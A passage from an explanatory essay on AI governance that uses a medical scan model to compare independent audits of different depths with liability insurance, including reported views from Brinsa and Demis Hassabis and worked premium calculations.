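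Private auditors may have access by contract, but an auditor that depends on the vendor for its next job has a reason to be lenient. The hospital reduces this problem by choosing and paying the auditor itself. A small clinic could not afford its own auditor, so several clinics might share one, as long as the auditor still sampled scans from each.

"Independently audited" also means little unless the buyer knows how deeply the auditor looked:

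| What the auditor does | What this could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Reads the vendor's report | Missing tests or unsupported claims |
| Recalculates the results from the vendor's records | Errors in the analysis |
| Draws and labels a new sample | Leaked test scans or biased labels |
| Keeps access after release | New failures and undeclared changes |

Brinsa reports that on 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a certification process proportionate to the risks "as we see it". Brinsa objects that whoever "we" includes would have great power over which evidence counts. He would allow a narrow check after a small change, but wants an independent assessment after a large increase in autonomy, under criteria published in advance. Published criteria would make it harder for a developer to negotiate a lighter audit. For the scan model, only a new sample can support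 the claimed failure rate, so the hospital should not accept the two cheaper kinds of audit on their own.

### Insurance instead of certification

A developer could instead be required to buy insurance against the harm its system causes. An insurer that underestimates the failure rate loses its own money, whereas an auditor usually risks only its reputation. Suppose one in 20 wrongly released patients makes a successful claim for $400,000. At one failure in 1,000 scans, the clinic's 100,000 scans a year would lead to five claims, and the insurer would have to charge at least $20 per scan to cover them. At 0.3 failures in 1,000, the minimum would fall to $6. The developer would have a strong reason to prove that its model fails less often, and the clinic could compare developers by their premiums.

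But the insurer needs the same evidence as the auditor. Car insurers can learn from claims over millions of miles, while a new version of the scan model has no claims history. The premium also leaves out harm to patients who never discover that the model missed something. If one model serves 1,000 hospitals, a bad update could harm patients at all of them in the same week, which makes it much harder for the insurer to spread the risk.

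Insurance also puts a price on harm without limiting it. If a safer cut-off would save $1.4 million in premiums but cost $3 million in extra referrals, a hospital that looked only at its budget would keep the less safe one. Insurance therefore works better alongside a certificate than in place of one. An insurer could refuse to cover uncertified models, and would then have a financial reason to check the evidence behind each certificate.
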